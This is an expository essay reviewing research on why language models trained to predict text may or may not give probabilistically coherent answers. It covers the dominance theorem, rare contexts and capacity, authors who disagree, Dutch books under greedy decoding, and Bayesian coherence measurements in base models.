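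Answers can still become coherent as a by-product of becoming accurate. Suppose A is true and the training text often contains the correct answers to both "Is A true?" and "Is A false?". If the model's probability of "yes" rises to 0.97 on the first question and falls to 0.02 on the second, the two probabilities add up to 0.99. Their sum can differ from 1 by no more than the two errors combined, which here is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The probabilities can therefore be most inconsistent where the model is unsure of the facts.

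Richardson and colleagues describe this by-product in logical terms. They treat a training text of n tokens as a statement that joins n claims with "and", each claim being that a certain token is right in its place. This is the strongest statement one can make about those claims, because it rules out all but one of their 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and so carries n bits of information. A consistency requirement such as "exactly one of these two answers is yes" rules out only half the combinations and carries one bit. A text that gives the right answers to both questions also implies this requirement. Richardson and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why next-token training works so well without encoding any relations between predictions. They also doubt that replacing it with consistency requirements would give a stronger training signal.

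### When the dominance theorem still applies

Suppose the training text asks "Is A true?" with frequency w₁ and "Is A false?" with frequency w₂, and always answers correctly. Let a and b be the model's probabilities of "yes". The two questions contribute the following amounts to the average loss:

- −w₁ ln a − w₂ ln(1 − b) if A is true
- −w₁ ln(1 − a) − w₂ ln b if A is false

Predd and colleagues allow such unequal weights, so the dominance theorem applies to any incoherent pair a and b. With equal frequencies, replacing 0.7 and 0.6 with about 0.555 and 0.445 saves 0.095 nats per pair of questions, whether A is true or false. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.)

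This transfer from events to training text needs three conditions:

1. Both questions occur in the training text with positive frequency.
2. The same fact settles both answers.
3. The network can represent the dominating forecast.

#### A question that never occurs

If the question "Is A false?" never appears in the training text, then w₂ is zero and the loss does not depend on b. Models with b equal to 0.1, 0.4 or 0.99 have the same loss if all their other probabilities are the same.

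Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this freedom in *Position* with a tiny artificial language. Every string in it, such as aaabbb, follows two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a small network on these strings, then gave it openings such as abaa, which break the second rule and so have zero probability in training. They checked whether the network would still complete these openings so that the numbers matched.

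It did so in an average of 43.7% of cases over 20 training runs. The researchers also trained one version with extra examples chosen to encourage the matching rule and another with extra examples chosen to discourage it. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss on the language itself, but their success rates on the impossible openings differed widely. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others when those solutions have the same loss.

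#### Answers that depend on different facts

People may ask "Will it rain tomorrow?" mostly when the sky is grey and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" mostly before a picnic in fine weather. Suppose the answer is "yes" 70% of the time for the rain question and 60% of the time for the dry question. If the text gives no other clue to the weather, a predictor minimizes its expected loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the rain question and 0.6 for the dry question.

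The two questions concern different days, so all four combinations of "yes" and "no" can occur. Every pair of forecasts is therefore coherent, and the theorem gives no correction. The contradiction appears only when a user asks both questions about the same day. Authors who disagree about a fact can have the same effect, since the loss then scores the model's predictions against what each of them wrote.

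#### A forecast the network cannot represent

A network too simple to distinguish "true" from "false" in a question must give the same probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" and "Is A false?". If A is true and the training text asks the first question nine times as often as the second, the network minimizes its loss by answering 0.9 to both, for an average loss of 0.33 nats. Its only coherent answer is 0.5 to both, which has an average loss of 0.69 nats.

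Answering 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce the loss whether A was true or false, but this network cannot give two different answers. Training therefore moves it away from coherence, to a pair of answers that add up to 1.8. The theorem guarantees only that some possible forecast is better, and training can reach only those the network can produce.

### Rare questions and limited capacity

Even when all three conditions hold, the loss weights each context by its frequency. Repairing the pair (0.5, 0.6) lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats in the context where it occurs. If an avoidable loss of that size occurs in one context in a billion, removing it lowers the average loss by 0.01 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹¹ nats. Adding more text of the same kind does not change this figure, because the context's share of the text stays the same.

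A model can learn from a context even if that context has a tiny effect on the average loss. A context that occurs once per billion tokens would appear 10,000 times in a run over ten trillion tokens. Whether the model learns from these occurrences depends on what else it could use the same parameters for.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured this competition in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed ordinary web text with biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on biographies of more people, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the mixture but about 80%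 of the facts at 40%.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model's capacity is limited, so it reaches the lowest loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of capacity. Storing a fact that appears less often than a threshold frequency reduces the loss less than using the same capacity for common web text, so the model does not learn that fact at all. The threshold falls as models grow. In one of their experiments, the fitted curve implies that a model ten times larger would learn facts that are about fourteen times rarer.

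A correction that makes two rare answers agree has to compete for capacity in the same way. Its chances of getting that capacity depend on how the model stores the underlying fact. In their theory, Gu and colleagues count all wordings of a fact together towards its frequency, which amounts to assuming that the model stores the fact once for all of them. If the model instead stores each wording separately, each must pass the frequency threshold on its own.

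### What "off-distribution" means here

A context is off-distribution if its frequency in training is zero, or so low that a different answer there would leave the average loss practically unchanged. The first half of this definition comes from Reizinger and colleagues, who use it for openings with zero probability in training. They also prove a result for very rare openings. In a standard mathematical model of text, they take a predictor that can pick up a task from examples in its prompt and construct another that cannot, although its divergence from the first is as small as one likes. This is possible because long enough prompts of examples are rare enough.

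Whether a question is off-distribution depends on its wording and format as much as its topic. "Is Paris the capital of France?" is a common question, but "State to three decimal places the probability that Paris is not the capital of France" may be off-distribution, even though it concerns the same fact. The dominance theorem gives no useful guarantee for a pair of questions if either one is off-distribution. Most chatbot conversations are probably off-distribution if exact wording counts, since long passages seldom recur word for word.

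The loss does not determine off-distribution answers. They can still be coherent, but any coherence has to come from how the model generalises.

### How coherence might spread

#### Shared weights

A network shares parameters across questions, so a single adjustment can change its answers in millions of contexts. Suppose ten million rare questions each carry an avoidable loss of 0.00000000001 nats on average. Correcting them one by one would hardly be worth the capacity. But a general rule, such as answering "Is A false?" with one minus the answer to "Is A true?", would save 0.0001 nats in total, and might also work for questions that never appear in the training text.

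*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers the nearest thing to a theory of this process, though it concerns only calibration. It groups a model's answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a large set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering its confidence on all of them would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining makes such corrections when the model can easily learn them. They prove that a model's confidence in the grouped answers is calibrated exactly when no correction of this type would reduce the loss. They assume that training finds all the easily learned corrections, and have partial theoretical support for this.

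The experiments support the theory. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters, but base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were not. The theory also predicts this, because a model can adjust its confidence from the first token only if it can already predict how it will answer, which it usually can't do before a long calculation.

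A simple correction for coherence could also lower the loss, but the theorem does not cover it. The corrections that Nakkiran and colleagues study depend on the model's confidence in its answer to one question, while a coherence correction also needs the answer the model would have given to a different question. Calibrated forecasts can be incoherent, as in the four-horse race, so removing every miscalibration might not make a model coherent.

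Sharing parameters can also do harm. The network that could not distinguish "true" from "false" gave contradictory answers because it used the same parameters for both questions.

#### Compact storage of facts

Storing a fact once takes less capacity than storing it separately for every way of asking about it. A model under pressure to save capacity might therefore develop a single store of facts, and its answers would then tend to agree with each other.

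Experiments on the "reversal curse" show that a model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" in training may be unable to complete "Bob's wife is", although the two sentences state the same fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders largely removes the failure, and attributes it to a bias towards the order of the text rather than to difficulty with inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing the training data.

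A model that learns to answer in both directions may still store the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models whose training method had overcome the reversal curse and found little evidence of one representation serving both directions. The forward and reverse versions seemed to be separate entries, and reversal worked only if training had made the model predict the name it later had to supply. If the entries are separate, each direction depends on its own training signal, and nothing forces the two to agree on an uncertain fact.

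Languages can divide a model's knowledge in the same way. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports that when the language of a text is informative and easy to detect, models sometimes form separate representations of a fact for each language very early in training. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text, which shares virtually no vocabulary with English. A fact had to be strongly represented in the English data to carry over, but that alone was not enough.

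Krestnikov (2026) tested the idea of compactness more directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the model no longer favored the correct solution and gave it 49%.

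This fits the idea that models favour whatever they can store compactly, whether or not it is true, but a further test counted against that idea. Krestnikov lengthened a false rule so that a model had to store 64 constants instead of one. If compactness were the cause, the correct solution's share should have risen, but it fell from 56% to 51%. He concludes that compression motivated the experiments but that they did not establish it as the mechanism.

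A model can also predict well while having an incoherent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied games, logic puzzles and navigation, where the true state of the world follows exact rules. In these settings, two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations, so a model that is coherent across contexts should accept the same continuations after both. The models did well on existing tests, but measures based on this principle showed that their implicit pictures of the world were much less coherent than they had seemed.

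#### Text that reasons about probability

Pretraining comes closest to scoring coherence directly when a text states the probabilities of both an event and its complement, as statistics lessons, betting columns and weather reports sometimes do. For example, a page may give the chance of rain as 30% and then the chance of a dry day as 70%. The model predicts the second figure with the first in its context, so any probability it puts on other figures raises the loss.

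The pretraining loss rewards the model for continuing consistently from a number already in the text. A new conversation about dry weather has no such number. The model could write down a chance of rain and subtract it from 100%, but it might write 30% in one conversation and 40% in another. Even with correct subtraction, it would then give one user a 30% chance of rain and another a 60% chance of a dry day.

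The model also has to learn the procedure. Gu and colleagues repeated their experiment with worked examples that calculate the slope of a line through two points, and found the same kind of threshold as for biographies. A model may be unable to do probability calculations if lessons in probability are too rare in its training data for its size.

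## Why a perfect text predictor can still give inconsistent answers

Dragonevskiy and Goldstein argue that more training of the same kind would not remove a model's contradictions, as it might if they came only from imperfect training, such as too little text or too small a network. Dragonevskiy considers a perfect text predictor, a model whose next-token probabilities match the training text exactly in every context, so that its loss is as low as possible. He shows that such a model can contradict itself when the people who wrote the text disagree. Goldstein considers models that spread their probability over several possible answers and must then output one, and he does not assume that they match the text perfectly.

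### Two authors who disagree

Suppose two critics each wrote half of all the text about a certain painting. Ann always calls it a forgery, and Ben always calls it genuine. Ann writes formally 70% of the time and casually 30% of the time, and Ben does the reverse.

A perfect text predictor can give different probabilities for the same answer when the style of the passage changes. For example, two critics, Ann and Ben, each write 100 passages containing the question "Is the painting a forgery?" Ann always answers "yes" and Ben always answers "no". If 70 of Ann's passages and 30 of Ben's are formal, then 70 of the 100 formal passages answer "yes", so the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after the question in a formal passage. The other 100 passages are casual, and only 30 of them are Ann's, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 after the same question in a casual passage.

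Dragonevskiy proves this for any strength of connection between style and author. Let r be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that Ann writes formally, and Ben casually, with probability (1 + r)/2. Because the critics are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(Ann | formal) = ½ · (1 + r)/2 ÷ [½ · (1 + r)/2 + ½ · (1 − r)/2] = (1 + r)/2.

The same calculation for a casual passage gives (1 − r)/2. The answer is "yes" exactly when Ann is the author, so these are also the best probabilities for "yes". In the example, r = 0.4.

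Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the painting is a forgery, and someone uses the two answers as prices for it. A bettor can sell them one ticket for $0.70 and buy an identical one from them for $0.30. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps $0.40 whether or not the painting is a forgery. In Dragonevskiy's theorem, this profit is r, which counts one ticket sold and one bought. Per unit of total stake, the arbitrage profit is r/2, or 0.2 here. Each answer is also 0.2 away from 0.5, its value in the nearest consistent pair.

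The answers can be consistent within each style even though they contradict each other across styles. If the critics also discuss "Is the painting genuine?" equally often and in the same styles, the formal answers to the two questions are 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1. This is because each critic's opinions are coherent, and a weighted average of coherent opinions is also coherent.

The dominance theorem doesn't prevent this, because the answers in the text depend on who wrote them. If the painting's true status determined both answers, replacing 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce the total loss by 0.17 nats, whether or not the painting was a forgery. But when the answers are scored against the critics' text, the same replacement increases the total loss by 0.16 nats on average. Training on this text would therefore make a consistent model less consistent, and neither more text of the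 same kind nor a larger network would change that.

The contradiction is larger when opinion is more evenly divided. If 99% of the text came from authors who agree with Ann and share her habits of style, the two answers would be 99.6% and 97.7%. This mechanism should therefore matter most for contested claims. Dragonevskiy's measurements on small models show more incoherence between question formats than within a format, which fits the theorem in one respect. He noticed this pattern after seeing the data and does not count it as a test.

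### Simulating a corpus or holding one view

One objection is that the predictor has done nothing wrong. Someone who finds a torn page about the painting, written in a formal style, should assign probability 0.7 to its author calling the painting a forgery, because style is evidence about the author. The two numbers are then estimates of different things, how often formal writers call it a forgery and how often casual writers do.

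Dragonevskiy agrees that the predictor makes no error of probability, but his reply concerns its use for answering questions. Whether a user asks about the painting formally or casually is no evidence about whether it is a forgery, so the answer should be the same for both wordings. He calls this requirement the law of one price. Training on the loss cannot teach a model this, because the loss contains no information about which wordings a user would treat as equivalent. By "defect", he means a mismatch between simulating a body of text and assisting a user. When the text is like the critics', no model can both reproduce it perfectly and give the same answer in both styles.

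The reply is convincing for the painting, but some wordings carry evidence. Someone who asks whether their rash is "erythema migrans", the medical name for a rash caused by Lyme disease, may already have seen a doctor who suspected it, while someone who asks about "a red ring on my leg" may not have. Dragonevskiy applies the law of one price only to wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent, but those wordings can still differ in the evidence they carry.

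He also concludes that closing the gap requires a new term in the training objective that compares answers across contexts, but his own example suggests another way. If the context identifies Ann as the author of the answer, a perfect predictor answers "yes" with probability 1 in both styles, because the style no longer provides any information about the author. Post-training that gives a model a single, stable persona might have a similar effect. It would help only on questions where the persona has a settled view, and the model would still have to work out that view consistently.

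### Stating the likeliest figure

The painting example concerns the probability of "yes", while the argument in Goldstein's preprint mainly concerns percentages that a model writes out.

Let A be "the Greens win the election" and B be "the Liberals win the election". A and B cannot both be true. A user asks a model in separate conversations for the probability of A, of B, and of "A or B". Goldstein imagines that the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about what the three answers should be. Each hypothesis is coherent, because its probabilities for A and B add up to its probability for "A or B".

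| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest figure | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Under greedy selection, the software always outputs the most probable answer. For A, the answer "30%" has probability 0.4 and the other two figures have 0.3 each, so the model outputs 30%. For the same reason, it outputs 40% for B. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", so that answer has a combined probability of 0.6 and is chosen over "70%". The model's answers therefore give the Greens a 30% chance, the Liberals a 40% chance, and "Greens or Liberals" only a 30% chance.

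The effect resembles vote-splitting. Hypothesis 1 wins the first two questions because its opponents are divided, and loses the third because they unite.

Goldstein turns these answers into a Dutch book with a prompt about a casino. The model must name the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if a given statement is true. With the same probabilities as before, it names $30 for A, $40 for B and $30 for "A or B". The casino sells the model the first two tickets for a total of $70 and buys the third from it for $30, so the model pays a net $40. If either party wins, the model collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The model therefore loses $40 in every case, and the casino makes an arbitrage profit of about $0.13 per dollar of total stake.

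A person unsure which of the same three hypotheses was true could avoid the loss by averaging the probabilities they give. For A, the average is 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. The averages for B and "A or B" are 25% and 46%. These are coherent because an average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. Goldstein attributes the inconsistency to the difference between finding the most likely statement about a probability and finding the probability itself.

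Chatbots usually draw their answers at random instead of always giving the most likely one. Goldstein notes that this makes the incoherence worse. In his example, three answers drawn in separate conversations would add up correctly only about 17% of the time. But random drawing also lets a user correct the problem by asking each question many times and averaging the replies, which would approach 21%, 25% and 46%. So the model's probabilities contain the coherent forecast, even though a single reply does not give it.

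### How much Goldstein has to assume

Goldstein's example of incoherence depends on the three assumptions below, so it doesn't establish his claim that the architecture of language models guarantees incoherence.

#### Answers that reflect one view of the facts

Goldstein assumes that a model's token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they depend on the content of sentences and are related to each other as that content requires. For example, the model should answer "yes" to "Is A true?" with the same probability that it answers "no" to "Is A not true?". In the election example, the answers to all three questions must come from the same three hypotheses with the same weights.

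He treats this as a requirement of ideal rationality, and cites the reversal curse as an example of what goes wrong without it. Yet a perfect text predictor can violate it, as the model trained on Ann and Ben does when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 or 0.3 for the same claim, depending on style. Dragonevskiy's argument therefore covers models that Goldstein's leaves out. A model's token probabilities may be inconsistent if they don't reflect one view of the facts, and even if they do, the figures it states may still contradict one another.

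A model might be able to make its answers coherent by giving up semantic coherence. Goldstein considers a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". With greedy selection, it answers "no" to A and to B but "yes" to "A or B". It could avoid this contradiction by treating A and B as basic questions and forcing its answer to "A or B" to be "no" because it answered "no" to both parts.

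The forced answer makes the model worse at predicting text. If 80% of the relevant text affirms "A or B", raising the probability of "no" from 0.2 to 0.51 increases the average log loss by about 0.2 nats per occurrence of the question. Goldstein expects training to counteract this change, since people who accept A also tend to accept "A or B". He leaves open whether such a procedure could make every answer coherent in a rich language.

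Some philosophers would accept denying A, denying B and affirming "A or B". They think a speaker may reasonably assert whatever seems most likely, so a set of good guesses can be inconsistent. Goldstein grants that this might excuse the model's assertions, but it doesn't excuse the casino bets, where the same pattern loses money.

#### Enough uncertainty about the figures

The model's answers can be incoherent in the way the table shows only if the most likely hypothesis has a probability below one half. If hypothesis 1 had a probability of 0.6, its answer would be the most likely one for all three questions, and the model would coherently answer 30%, 40% and 70%.

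The other hypotheses must also disagree about A and about B but agree about "A or B". Changing one number in the table can remove this agreement. If hypothesis 3 gave B a 15% chance, it would give "A or B" 35%, and hypothesis 1's figure would again be the likeliest answer to every question. For such cases, Goldstein gives the further example of asking whether the probability of "A or B" is either 30% or 35%. Hypotheses 2 and 3 would together make "yes" the likeliest answer, which contradicts the model's stated figures for A and B. Only an unusual question would expose this contradiction, though, while the original one appears in ordinary requests for forecasts.

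A model could avoid both problems by being certain which figure to state. People are mostly certain of their own credences, even when they are unsure about the world. Goldstein gives two reasons why language models will not have this certainty. One is that training includes a term that penalises extreme predictions. The log loss alone does not do this. If a context always continues the same way, the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 1.

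His other reason is better. Texts contain many different estimates of the same chance, so a good text predictor should spread its probability over many figures. But this depends on the text. If a single forecaster wrote all of it and took every figure from one probability distribution, a perfect predictor would predict those figures with certainty, and they would be coherent. The architecture and the loss would be the same as before, so they don't guarantee incoherence by themselves.

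Post-training weakens the assumption further because, as Wagner and Abend noted, reward alone would push all the probability onto one answer. That wouldn't ensure coherence, however. A model could put all its probability on answering 30%, 40% and 30%.

#### Answers chosen by token probability

Goldstein's remaining assumption is that software chooses a model's outputs by their token probabilities. This is true of chatbots generally, including post-trained ones, but it leaves open how the network computes those probabilities. A network could compute the weighted average internally and give "21%" a probability close to 1, and the software would still be choosing by token probability.

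His contrast between predicting text and calculating a value therefore seems too sharp, because predicting text can require a calculation. To predict the number after "the average of 10 and 20 is", a model needs some way of finding 15. But training on text full of conflicting forecasts may not reward a model for averaging when someone asks for a forecast.

### Three ways a model might avoid the Dutch book

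#### Staying consistent within a conversation

If a user asks all three questions in one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the context. A model that has learned the rules of probability can then put nearly all its probability on the answer "70%" for "A or B" after stating 30% for A and 40% for B. Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents coherence here.

The probabilities a model gives can depend on the order of the questions. In the election example, a model that first gives A a 30% chance should then answer according to hypothesis 1, with 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If the first question is about "A or B", the model answers 30%, which rules out hypothesis 1, so it should then give A a 10% or 20% chance. Each conversation is coherent, but the two users get different probabilities for A.

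Goldstein suggests treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the sensitivity of models' behaviour to prompts may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They consider two replies. One again treats each session as a separate agent, and the other holds that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varying answers. They leave the matter open.

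Even if each conversation counts as a separate agent, that doesn't help someone who compares forecasts from different conversations. Goldstein's argument applies to the forecasting systems he discusses because they query the model about each event separately.

#### Holding coherent credences inside

A model might have coherent credences that differ from the probabilities it states. Researchers could look for them in the yes-and-no ratio that Hofweber and colleagues propose as a model's credence, or in the network's internal activity. For the second approach, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate the probability that a sentence is true from the numbers inside the network as it processes that sentence.

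In the election example, the yes-and-no ratios could be coherent. If the model's probability for "yes" is the average across its three hypotheses, the ratios are 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein's argument applies to the model's answers, and he accepts that something coherent may underlie them.

He objects that such internal states would not be beliefs. People's beliefs combine with their desires to produce actions, roughly by showing which action is most worthwhile. Token probabilities produce an output because it is likely, and desire plays no part. He imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities, and claims that this person could not avoid accepting the casino's losing bets.

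This seems wrong. A person with that much control could give a probability of 1 to the answers "$21", "$25" and "$46", and the casino could not make a Dutch book against them. The trapped person loses only if something forces them to spread their probability over several prices, which is the uncertainty assumption again. Still, a coherent state doesn't help a user who sees only the stated figures if those figures don't reflect it.

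#### Working out the average

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could list the three hypotheses, weight them and calculate the average, 21%. Once the calculation is in the context, 21% is also the most likely continuation, so Goldstein's contrast between the most likely figure and the average no longer applies.

Averaging makes separate answers coherent only if the model uses the same hypotheses and weights each time. Suppose it uses weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when asked about A and about B, but 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 when asked about "A or B". It then gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 50% for "A or B". The casino can still make a guaranteed profit, but reasoning has reduced it from $40 to $4.

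Post-training could encourage averaging by rewarding forecasts for their accuracy. Under the Brier score or log loss, a forecaster who gives the three hypotheses those weights minimises the expected penalty by reporting 21% for A, not 30%. The reward would then depend on who won the election, a fact common to all three questions, rather than on which figure an author wrote. It would still score each answer separately, without comparing the three.

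Evidence from real models supports a weaker conclusion than Goldstein's. Andrews reports that researchers have exploited language models with Dutch books, so the problem is not just hypothetical. He also cites a finding that later generations of models depart less from rational choice than earlier ones. This suggests that next-word prediction does not determine how large the departures are, though it does not show that they will disappear.

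### Whether a text predictor ought to be coherent

Calling a model irrational for these contradictions assumes that it ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether it ought to be depends on its training. They consider base models "arational", meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to them, because these models learn to match text that contradicts itself. People, by contrast, learn from a world without contradictions, so their beliefs shouldn't contain any either.

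Hofweber and colleagues add that a base model trained on sufficiently contradictory text might give both a claim and its negation a credence above 50%. Suppose two critics wrote all the text about a painting, which Ann considers a forgery and Ben considers genuine. Ann wrote 70% of the passages that ask "Is the painting a forgery?", and Ben wrote 70% of those that ask "Is the painting genuine?" A perfect predictor answers "yes" to each question with probability 0.7, so the two credences add up to 1.4 even though the model predicts the text perfectly.

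According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model trained to be truthful is different. Its credences should be close to 1 for true claims and close to 0 for false ones. The dominance theorem then gives a reason for coherence. They acknowledge that human ratings complicate this, because they reward what the raters believe, and raters can be wrong.

*Are Language Models Rational?* thus fits Dragonevskiy's distinction between simulating text and assisting a user. On both accounts, a base model's contradictions can accurately reflect what people write, but they become faults when the aim is to tell a user what is true. Goldstein applies a stricter standard. He asks whether a model could be ideally rational, and counts next-word prediction as an obstacle whatever the developers intended.

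Other philosophers question how much follows from the way these systems work. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that describing models as next-token predictors is incomplete. If they are also advice givers and trip planners, people can reasonably hold them to the standards of those roles. This supports expecting chatbots to be coherent, but doesn't show that they are. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) is closer to Hofweber's description of base models. It argues that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, in a way that is neither rational nor irrational.

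The distinction also makes test results harder to interpret. A chatbot has usually been trained first to match contradictory text and then to give answers that people rate as truthful. If it contradicts itself, it may have reasoned badly about the world, or it may have accurately learned the contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that researchers can separate these explanations only by controlling how contradictory the pretraining text is, which probably means training models from scratch on artificial text.

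## Coherence in models trained only to predict text

Post-training can change the probabilities that pretraining produced, so chatbots are poor evidence of the effects of text prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, but post-trained models were not. If a base model's answers agree across contexts that the training loss scores separately, training on prediction alone has produced the agreement.

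### Bayes' theorem as a test

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, tested whether base models respond to evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or Charles Dickens, and the speaker mentions a taste for subtle irony. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of Austen against Dickens by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the remark is from an Austen reader than from a Dickens reader. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

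log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)].

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two authors and x is the remark. The left side is the observed update, the change in the model's log odds. The right side is the expected update. All six terms are probabilities of text. For example, P(c₁) is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is", and P(x | c₁) is the probability of the remark after a text that names Austen. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between observed and expected updates over many such cases.

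The chain rule does not make the two sides equal, because a text that names Austen and then mentions irony is a different string from one that mentions irony first. A high BCC therefore has to come from what the model learned.

GPT-4o wrote the test material, which covers ten categories such as novelists and yields 6,460 comparisons. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families. The gradient is the slope of the best-fit line for observed against expected updates, and would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

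| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
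| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Every model that Imran and colleagues tested had a positive BCC, so the models show some coherence even in comparisons that are not part of the training loss. A model could show this coherence without having a general procedure for applying Bayes' theorem. If ordinary text links Austen with irony in both orders, the model could learn each order separately, and its updates would still roughly match.

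### What a correlation misses

A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose Austen and Dickens start at even odds and the remark is eight times as probable from an Austen reader. Bayes' theorem then gives Austen a probability of 89%. A model that moves its log odds only 0.4 times as far as the theorem requires gives Austen 70%. If all its updates were too small by that same factor, its BCC would be the maximum of 1, even though no single probability distribution would fit its numbers.

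The real models fall short. Even the largest Qwen model has a gradient of 0.48, and about a quarter of its updates go in the wrong direction. Random scatter can flatten a fitted line, but it doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the spread of this model's updates is only about 0.65 times the spread of the expected ones (the gradient divided by the correlation). Imran and colleagues do not know why the models under-update. They found that the gradient was lower for less probable remarks, and suspect that their test remarks were too improbable compared with the options.

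Average error would also be a flawed measure, because it would be zero for a model that gave every token the same probability and so never updated or expected to. Imran and colleagues think this kind of bias may explain why Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who used an error measure, found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which applies the BCC to models playing games, describes it as a measure of self-consistency. Like coherence, the BCC does not measure accuracy.

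### Size, training data and capability

Across the models tested, the BCC has a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The training text or method probably matters too, because the Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters scores 0.66, almost as high as a Pythia model nearly ten times its size. Within a family, where training text and method vary less, the BCC also rises with size, except between the two largest GPT-2 models.

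Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved at many points in training, which allows a separate test of the amount of data. In four Pythia models, the BCC tended to rise during training, but the trend was not statistically significant. Four models are too few to rule out an effect, and the test did not vary the kind of text used in training.

The BCC rose significantly with scores on four of six capability benchmarks, which cover hard reasoning tasks, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and competition mathematics. Its correlations with scores on the other two, which cover instruction following and multistep reasoning over stories, were positive but not significant. Larger models usually do better on benchmarks, so these results cannot show whether capability contributes anything beyond size. Comparing models of the same size but different scores would be more informative.

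### Models trained on consistent authors

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, controlled the training text completely. They used an artificial language that can state only the order of 200 objects, where "a R b" means that a comes before b and "a S b" means that a comes after b. For each of 60 collections of text, they simulated 15 authors, each with a consistent ordering of the objects. The simulated authors agreed about the order of between 5% and 75% of the objects.

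The researchers then trained a new network on each collection. The networks learned to fill in hidden symbols and complete texts, which differs slightly from next-token prediction but still rewards only prediction. A network's credence in "a R b" was the probability it gave to R in the blank between a and b.

After this training, the credences in a sentence and its negation added up to 1. This is a weak success, because R and S are alternatives for the same blank, where the probabilities sum to 1 by design. The networks did much worse on tests that compared different contexts. Their credences changed with the order of the preceding sentences, and they broke the multiplication rule, under which P(A) × P(B | A) must equal P(B) × P(A | B).

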